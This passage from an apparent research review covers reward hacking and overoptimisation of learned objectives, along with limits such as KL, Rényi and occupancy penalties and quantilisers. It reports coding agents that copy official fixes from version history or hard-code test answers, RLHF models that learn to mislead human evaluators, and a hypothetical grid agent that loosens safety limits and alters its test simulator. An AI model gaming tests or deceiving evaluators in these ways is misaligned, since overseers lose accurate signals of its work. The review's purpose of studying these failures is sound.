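| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 59.5% | 88.1% |

A third detector, based on another measure of distance, scored 45.2 per cent on the COVID-19 task. Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and a designer who does not know how an objective is flawed cannot tell which detector to use. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, which one author labelled, so the exact figures are uncertain. A more basic problem is that the detectors measure difference from the trusted policy, and a much better policy will also differ from it.

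### When a larger policy does no more harm

Larger networks sometimes did better by both measures. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, the objective rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger policies steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. (Some policies instead exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

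Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. The results were similar whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. One possible explanation they give is that optimisation mostly reweights what the initial policy already does, and a larger initial policy is a more accurate model of the human demonstrations that trained it.

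These findings are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, whose driving policies were trained from scratch. With no reference policy to stay near, a larger network could settle on a completely different strategy, one that small networks may have been unable to represent. Gao and colleagues compared two policies at equal distances from their starting points. Both had learned from the same demonstrations, and one was only five times larger than the other.

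A capability gain can make the same KL divergence more dangerous by changing the reference policy. Suppose some answer exploits the reward model. An older reference policy, which lacks the knowledge to write it, produces it once in a billion attempts, and a newer one produces it once in a thousand. Best-of-100 then returns the answer about once in ten million prompts with the older policy and about once in ten with the newer one. The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 3.6 in both cases. A designer can therefore reuse a KL budget with some confidence for a larger model of the same kind, but with much less for a model with new abilities.

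Gao and colleagues also warn that their fitted curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their own policies were too weak to do.

### Whether newer language models exploit their objectives more

Recent evidence on learned scores mostly concerns the reward models, not the policies. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one exploiting a weakness in scoring. On average the models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, but all of them had weak spots. One model of 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time on an attack called hedge stripping, which, judging by its name, removes expressions of doubt.

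The 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack, so someone choosing among published reward models cannot use size as a guide to robustness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that larger reward models withstand optimisation better, because that experiment varied size within one family of models and kept the data the same. Neither experiment measured whether a newer policy finds more of these weaknesses than an older one. The 2022 comparison of two policy sizes is still more direct evidence on that.

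There is much more evidence about coding agents, language models that write and run programs over many steps. Their objective is usually to pass a set of automated tests. This objective doesn't have to be learned from preferences, but it is still only a proxy for a working program. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed on five benchmarks. It counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed that the agent knowingly chose to use a specific way around the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects.

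| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common violation was searching the project's version history, which in many tasks still contained the official fix. In one case, an agent listed the history of the relevant files, recognised the fix from its title, and displayed the complete solution. The older models had the same opportunity, but on 25 of the 49 tasks Fable 5 committed a violation and Opus 4.7 did not. The reverse happened on only one task. The capability-gain argument predicts this pattern.

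The newest models, which are more capable still, reversed this rise. Part of the fall for Fable 5.1 comes from tasks that it failed once it stopped exploiting them, since failed tasks drop out of the comparison. But Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67 per cent) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the fall remains. It might reflect better training or different test conditions. Luo and colleagues did not equalise the models' access to version histories or the internet, so they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. The same doubt applies to the earlier rise. The language models that judged the attempts also treated each pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, so they would miss a sufficiently subtle exploit.

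A different method gives a different trend. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. The researchers kept back other tests that combined the same features, and defined the reward hacking gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

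Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, though length explained only a fifth of the variation. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

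Both exploitation and ordinary failure can contribute to a gap of this kind. One agent exploited the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to them. Another agent might write features that work separately but fail together because it designs large programs poorly. Stronger models make fewer design mistakes, so their smaller gaps do not show that they exploit tests less often.

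Two other benchmarks suggest that task difficulty may explain why the trends differ. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant change in reward hacking over time, and a decline with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but notes that hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games with built-in exploits. For most models and games, hacking became more frequent as the games became harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Models that kept a memory between games tended to continue hacking once they had started.

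A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also complete more tasks honestly, so greater capability can either raise or lower the rate of hacking. Under a pass-or-fail objective, an honest solution already gets the highest possible score, so an exploit offers an advantage only if it is easier or more likely to succeed. On a fixed set of tasks, hacking can therefore rise as models become able to find the exploits, then fall as they become able to solve the tasks without them. Hacking may still be common on the hardest tasks people give each new model.

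A learned score, unlike a test suite, usually has no level that means "fully correct", so a strange output can outscore the best honest one. A system that can produce both still has an incentive to choose the strange one. Falling rates of test hacking are therefore weak evidence about whether a more capable system will exploit a reward model.

### When people judge the outputs less reliably

Greater capability can also damage a learned objective by making the preference labels less reliable. As systems take on harder work, people struggle more to tell whether an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues describe coding agents that already write more code than any developer can review. If a system also learns to make its answers persuasive, people labelling new comparisons may favour answers that only look correct.

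Suppose people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90 per cent of the time. A score fitted with the Bradley-Terry model then puts the correct answer ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the wrong answers become so convincing that people choose correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the lead falls to 0.4. At 40 per cent, the score ranks the wrong answer first, with a lead of 0.4.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested part of this using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained on an imperfect reward that stood in for human approval learned to persuade human evaluators even when its answers were wrong. The researchers also trained a model directly on whether its answers were correct. On 160 questions judged by evaluators, its correctness increased, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Under the imperfect reward,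 both approval and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much more.

The two models had the same kind of training and differed only in their reward. A designer who chose between them by approval could pick the wrong one. On the question-answering task, the model trained for correctness gave unconvincing explanations, because its reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The programming task shows that a more competent system can also be easier to judge, since evaluators of the model trained for correctness became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

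The experiment shows that models could already learn to mislead people in 2024, without anyone asking them to. It varies the reward and not the model's capability, so it doesn't test whether stronger models mislead people more.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) turn the capability-gain argument into a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The theorem covers objectives they call consequentialist, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the system brings them about. An objective that rewards imitating people's actions falls outside the theorem.

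In this model, an environment assigns each policy a probability distribution over outcomes, and every outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes an objective without knowing the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score under that objective. The agent represents the limit of capability gains because it can find every available option.

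Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, which the designer sets between V_p + σ_p/2 and V₀. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average value that a policy can achieve when it is chosen with no information about the environment or human values. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for example, falls over and lies there. The primordial value, V_p, is the best average value from maximising an objective chosen with no information, and σ_p is the standard deviation of the result. A highly capable robot will pursue such an objective competently and may rearrange the world to suit it. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect V_p to be near zero and V₀ to be well above it.

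An imaginary coding agent for an electricity company illustrates the difference. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, engineers are unlikely to accept any of its changes. But if it competently minimises outages, it may notice that most of them are protective shutdowns and loosen the safety limits that trigger them. It may also alter the simulator used to test its code so that the tests still pass. These changes could cause a serious blackout.

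The theorem also uses attainability, which is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let q = V_p + σ_p/2. If average performance is to reach the threshold, the objective must contain at least

I ≥ (1/p) · [V† · log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

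bits of information about true value. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V† and q. With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.33 million bits.

Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which, so the objective has to work for any of them. The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, an objective chosen at random ranks a safe outcome first in about 1 per cent of the groups. Raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. Information about one group does not help with the others,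 so the objective needs a million times as much in total, or at least 2.33 million bits.

| Attainability | Bits needed if q = 0.01 | Bits needed if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,330 | 8,970 |
| One in a million | 2.33 million | 8.97 million |
| One in a billion | 2.33 billion | 8.97 billion |

Each comparison label supplies at most one bit, so getting 2.33 million bits from labels alone would take at least 2.33 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues. But a reward model normally starts as a language model, which has already learned much about what people value, and 2.33 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes. At this attainability, the requirement is not obviously out of reach.

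Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic requirements are far larger. An outcome for the coding agent is its entire future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable. They conclude that a designer would have to specify millions or billions of such outcomes. The formula supports multiplying the requirement by the number of groups more clearly than it supports needing terabytes for each group. With V† at 0.5, halving q adds only about half a bit, so requiring one terabyte per group would take about 16 trillion halvings. That is possible only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all outcomes and nothing connects one safe outcome with another.

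### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

The basic version of the theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one power cut is bad gives no information about whether another is. Real reward models, however, are useful because they generalise between similar outcomes.

A second theorem allows some generalisation. It divides the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and different cells remain independent. The bound has the same form, except that p now refers to the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help very little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If every outcome in a cell is attainable in exactly the same environments, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome.

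This is the weakest step in the argument. The futures in which the grid runs normally differ in countless details, and a capable agent could probably bring about one of them in nearly every environment, even if it could not bring about any particular one. If the agent can reach a cell this broad half the time, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 4.7. The theorem requires cells to have equal value throughout and to be independent of one another, so "the grid runs normally" may not qualify as a cell. Still, the size of the bound depends on how broadly human values generalise, which the theorem takes as given. Even a very low bound would not make an objective safe, because having enough information is necessary but not sufficient.

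The theorem also requires that the outcomes an agent can attain be independent of what people value. This is doubtful, since many outcomes are attainable because people wanted them and arranged the world to make them possible.

Another assumption is that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. If people can update the objective during use, they need to provide information only about the outcomes the agent becomes able to reach, rather than about a million groups in advance. Marklund and colleagues name this as a possible remedy but leave open when it would work.

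Finally, the results assume that the agent maximises its objective exactly, with complete knowledge. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters, and the deployed system may not be explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not settle whether such systems are safe. Their claim in the abstract that the results "apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines" therefore covers such an objective only when something maximises it fully and the other conditions hold.

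Relaxing exact maximisation gives a more hopeful result, which they name Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ choose at random among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a distribution P that maximises

ω · E_P[U] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where ω is the optimisation pressure. The theorem states that, however few bits the designer can communicate, some objective and some positive ω give a higher average value than V₀. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value.

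One can see why from the effect of very light pressure. When ω is small, average true value changes by approximately

ω · Cov(U, V)

where the covariance is over the policies in P₀. Even a little information is enough to build an objective that tends to score the better of these policies higher, so a small step in its direction helps. The covariance says nothing about policies far from P₀, where strong pressure would lead. This agrees with the rise and fall in the experiments on learned scores. But the theorem only proves that a suitable objective and pressure exist. It does not supply a way to find them, and the improvement over V₀ may be tiny.

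### A later definition of catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace their earlier definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They explain that the earlier one depended on what a very capable agent would achieve with an objective unrelated to human values. That is a difficult factual question, and they did not want the meaning of "catastrophe" to depend on the answer.

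The new definition uses two other reference points. Baseline value, V_b, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, V_o, is the expected value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want. More exactly, it comes from the probability distribution over courses of events that has the shortest computer program, among those independent of human values. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

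V ≤ η · V_o + (1 − η) · V_b

A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below baseline and is catastrophic only to a tiny degree, while an agent that undoes everything people have built is catastrophic to a degree near 1. Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0 for a small grid world where a person has been moving towards a preferred square. An agent there is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if its expected value is 3.9 or less.

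One argument that orthogonal value is as bad as the name "catastrophe" implies uses the building game Minecraft. In the example, a player has spent years building a city, and something then fills each of the game's billion cells with a random type of block. A very short program can describe this change, and the result almost certainly contains no city. It is also very unlikely to contain the things the player would hate most, such as buildings shaped like giant spiders if the player has a phobia of them. Orthogonal value therefore represents the result of indifference rather than malice, and indifference is the usual concern about misaligned AI. The argument is informal and relies on ordinary programming languages having no short programs for good cities.

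The definition applies to expected value, so it can miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent in the grid world achieves a value of 9 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0 in the other. Its expected value is 8.91, which is above the baseline, so its performance is not catastrophic to any positive degree. A designer who cares about the failed run needs to limit the probability of such failures as well as set a minimum for expected value. The lower bound of 2.33 million bits relies on the earlier definition and may not hold under the new one, because baseline and orthogonal value need not equal the quantities in the bound's formula.

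## Limiting how hard the learned objective is optimised

A designer who can't remove every error from a learned score can still limit how hard the system optimises it. Marklund and colleagues proved that optimising a suitable objective to some degree does better than not optimising it at all, but their proof doesn't give the right amount. The designer has to choose what to limit, such as distance from the reference policy or the range of options, and how tightly.

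### The KL penalty

The most common limit is the KL penalty described earlier, which subtracts λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the expected score. Under the best policy, the probability of each output y is its reference probability times exp(r(y)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A larger λ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model usually scores the finished answer, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word).

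Gans's three outputs illustrate the effect of λ. The rare third output scores slightly higher than the first, 0.64 against 0.62, even though it is worth only 0.4 and the first is worth 0.9.

| λ | KL divergence | Chance of the third output | Mean learned score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 6% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
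| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Optimisation multiplies the odds of the third output against the first by exp(0.02/λ), because their scores differ by 0.02. That factor is 1.6 at λ = 0.04, 55 at 0.005 and almost 500 million at 0.001. The penalty therefore protects people only when λ is large compared with the margins by which bad outputs outscore good ones, and the designer doesn't know those margins.

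In 2022 Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does more than slow the policy down. They varied its size and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the learned score without measurably raising the gold score. It also made the gold score level off sooner, so they compare it to early stopping, which ends training before the policy has moved far. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

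If this holds, a designer could save copies of the policy during training and keep the best one. Choosing that copy, like choosing λ, requires a more reliable measure than the learned score. The amount of preference data is only a rough guide to how the KL budget should grow.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. This is compatible with the 2022 result, since the 2025 paper compared the penalty with no limit at all, not with early stopping.

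*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty preserves the variety of a capable model's outputs but lowers accuracy in training, and that it can stop a weak model from learning what it needs.

### Large changes at a small KL cost

A large change in behaviour can produce only a small KL divergence. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then a short answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. If the reference policy gives some answer 1 per cent of the time, making that answer certain adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence, however long the reasoning is. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a per-token penalty therefore favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning unchanged.

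The penalty is also small when a policy drops good outputs. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's outputs, measured by probability, incurs a penalty of only ln 2, or about 0.7. *ARMOR* (2026) found that models under a weak penalty could collapse onto a few shortcuts that the reference policy already contained, while a very strong penalty suppressed both useful and harmful changes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty and found that the penalty delayed a collapse but did not prevent it. Those rewards did not come from human preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

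Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a problem with the reference policy. Designers want the system to stay close to people they trust, but the reference policy is usually a learned imitation of people. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times because it has not seen enough data to rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

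Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. In an unprecedented situation, such an imitator must give some probability to any simple behaviour. An agent can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to a simple plan that nearly maximises its objective. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the length of the programs needed to describe the event, the objective and one further number. More training data barely help, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

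In another experiment, Mixtral, a language model, played both a teacher and a student. Training rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies, under a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the trained one in 89 per cent of comparisons, and in 85 per cent when the budget was 10.

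Making the conversation longer under the same total budget did not make silence less common, even though the KL divergence per token fell. The experiment confirms that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour with little KL divergence, but it does not test the claim about plans that nearly maximise an objective.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and any policy within a finite KL budget of the imitator must do the same. The guarantee requires the correct model to be among the plausible ones. Nobody has a practical version for large models, and people would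 have to be available to help.

### When a few huge errors dominate the score

A KL limit can also fail when the learned score's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution. The learned score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The distribution of X has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of t. This is true if that probability is 1/t³, for example, but not if X is normally distributed.

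Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that light-tailed errors do little harm if they are independent of true value. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each output by

exp(U/λ) = exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ)

Because the true value V and the error X are independent, the factor containing X does not change the distribution of V. The policy therefore shifts towards high true value as strongly as it would without any error. If V is normal with a variance of 1, its mean rises by 1/λ, so halving the penalty weight λ doubles the gain. If V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise its mean indefinitely.

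With heavy tails, the policy has a cheap alternative. It can behave like the reference policy almost always, but with probability c/t choose an output whose error exceeds t. These outputs contribute at least c to the average error, and the KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

In this example, c = 10 and P(X > t) = 1/t³. The last column uses Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of how far a policy has moved.

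| Error threshold, t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

As t rises, the KL divergence approaches zero but the contribution to the score remains. If c is also made larger, the policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. If V has a light tail, average true value meanwhile returns to the reference policy's level, because behaviour has hardly changed. If the probability of a large error fell like e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay near c instead of approaching zero.

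The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence. They are more worried about methods that hold KL divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme.

To see whether the errors of real reward models have heavy tails, researchers examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence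 of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

These measurements suggest light tails, but that does not make the reward models safe. Light-tailed errors can still depend on true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this explains the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. In one of their examples, V is normal with a variance of 1, and the score has errors with a variance of 4 only where V lies between −1 and 1. The errors are zero on average at every value of V. But the highest scores come almost entirely from those mediocre outputs, so average true value stops rising at about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which overlooks that outputs near 1 need slightly smaller errors to win.)

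A bounded score would rule out heavy tails, but it would also remove information when true value is extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its designer capped the score, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a much larger one.

Another response is to replace KL divergence with a measure that charges more for rare, large changes. Rényi divergence of order α is

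D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = ln E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α] / (α − 1), for α > 1

where the average is over the reference policy's outputs. Raising the ratio to a power makes it expensive to turn a very rare output into a merely rare one, as the last column above shows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in learned score for a broad family of heavy tails. The power law in the table is heavier still and falls outside that family. They also show that best-of-n keeps score inflation under control for the same family.

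In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Ordinary scores looked light-tailed, so they were raised to powers of 6, 8 and 10, which kept their order but stretched the extremes. The gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. A further experiment, in which policies exploited weaknesses in a reward model, showed the same pattern without artificial stretching.

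Part of this advantage may come from a stronger limit. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and for any given policy, Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as KL divergence. The theorem limits only the learned score, so it doesn't guarantee that true value will rise.

### Limiting the situations a system reaches

When a system acts over many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. Suppose a robot steps left or right with equal probability under the reference policy, and steps right 60 per cent of the time under a new policy. The KL divergence per step is only 0.02. After 1,000 steps under the new policy, the robot will be about 200 steps to the right of where it started, whereas under the reference policy it would rarely end up more than 100 steps away in either direction.

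Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore limit changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. They measure change by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = E_π[μ_π/μ_ref − 1]

where μ_π and μ_ref are the two policies' occupancy measures. (Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so this measure also charges heavily for large ratios.)

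Suppose U and V have a correlation r over the situations and actions of the reference policy. Let G_U and G_V be the gains in U and V over that policy, each in standard deviations. Then

G_V ≥ (1/r) · [G_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

This is because U, measured in standard deviations, is the sum of r times V and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with V under the reference policy. A policy at divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², so any further gain in U must come from V.

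With r = 0.8, G_U = 3 and χ² = 16, true value must rise by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If the same gain in U requires a χ² of 36, the bound is −0.75, so true value may fall. The designer needs an estimate of r, which requires some measurement of V on the reference policy's behaviour. The guarantee holds even if the score is arbitrarily wrong in situations the reference policy rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee in general.

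They tested the idea on tasks including three from Pan and colleagues. In their version of the insulin task, the objective prioritises saving money on insulin, while true reward measures health. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, so that its actions stayed close to the reference policy's while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

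| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The limit on situations helped most in the insulin and tomato tasks. In the traffic task, it did only slightly better than limiting actions, and a version that counted only situations did worse. The results use each method's best λ, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward. Occupancy measures are also harder to work with because another neural network must estimate the divergence during training.

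For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limiting situations is equivalent to limiting actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any option can become than it is under a reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal. The system ranks the reference policy's options by U, keeps the top-ranked options that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the options that policy might choose.

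Each option in the top fraction becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and every option below it drops out. If C is any harm that cannot be negative, then

E[C | quantiliser] ≤ (1/q) · E[C | π_ref]

The designer does not have to know which options are harmful. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million uses, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 uses. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but quantilisation gives the highest expected U of any policy that meets it.

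Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy is a much looser constraint than quantilising. The quantiliser's divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6, but another policy with the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38 per cent of the time.

The risk still adds up over repeated use. If each use carries an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent over 1,000 uses and 63 per cent over 10,000. Keeping the total below 1 per cent over 10,000 uses would require q = 1, which means no optimisation. The risk can also multiply within a plan. If the system quantilises each of three steps separately with q = 0.01, a harmful three-step sequence can become a million times more likely. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

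In Gans's example, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 returns the third output 4 per cent of the time and the first otherwise, for a mean true value of 0.88, slightly better than the best KL penalty achieves. With q = 0.1 the mean falls to 0.80, and with q = 0.02 the quantiliser always returns the third output, whose true value is 0.4. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this pattern, in which lowering q seems to improve performance until the quantiliser fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that also quantilise.

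The guarantee also depends on what the objective leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true value as *U* + *I*, where *U* is the learned objective and *I* is the part it leaves out. If *I* is never positive and averages −*k* under the reference policy, a quantiliser loses at most *k*/*q* from *I*. Suppose instead that *I* is +1 for 90 per cent of the reference policy's behaviour and −9 for the rest. The average is zero, so people see nothing wrong, yet a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 might select only the behaviour worth −9. If *I* has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If *I* has neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

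Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. The quantilisers did better than full optimisation on all three, but clearly better than plain imitation on only one, in which a simulated robot hops forward. In video pinball, where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation, possibly because there were too few examples, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded games is only 38.

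Carey's quantilisers learned by imitating the best demonstrations. It is less clear how to train them for larger systems, and a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantiliser an open problem. A simple approximation is to sample many outputs and pick at random from the top few, but this relies on a trustworthy reference policy. If that policy imitates people but gives some probability to things they would never do, a quantiliser can make those more likely too.

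*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extends the idea to an agent that moves among states, a few of which give false rewards. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If 1 per cent of states give false rewards, its long-run loss is at most 19 per cent of the maximum reward, under assumptions that include being able to stay in any state. Visiting every state first would be unacceptable where a single visit could do permanent harm.

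### Narrow tasks and approved options

A designer can also reduce the number of options the system considers. Arbital suggests giving an advanced system one limited task instead of an objective that covers everything people value. U then has to capture only the part of V that matters for the task, and the system needs to search only widely enough to find an adequate plan. According to Arbital, this should reduce unforeseen maxima but not eliminate them.

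Conservative boundaries go further by permitting only options similar to ones that people have approved. The penalties in the heroin example allowed everything except what the programmers had listed, so any harmful option they forgot would remain available. A conservative boundary excludes forgotten options, and if one of them was good, only its benefit is lost.

In the earlier example of answer length, people compared answers of 100 to 300 words. A system restricted to that range writes 300 words, for a true value of 2.1. It misses the best answer, which has a value of 2.5, but avoids the 2,000-word answer, which has a value of −20.

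Designers can enforce such a boundary by giving everything outside it a reference probability of zero. As Zhao notes, a KL penalty then excludes those outputs, however high they score. Drawing the boundary is the difficult part. A limit on length is easy to check, but "similar to an approved plan" requires a measure of similarity, and a capable system may find a plan that counts as similar but differs in a way that matters.

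### What a limit gives up

People optimise a score to get better results than the reference policy gives, and limiting the optimisation means losing some of that improvement. The loss may be small if the score is already misleading near its maximum. In the earlier worked example, best-of-100 obtained 94 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Where the score is accurate, a limit prevents real improvements. Cohen and colleagues say that their method could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the best performance possible.

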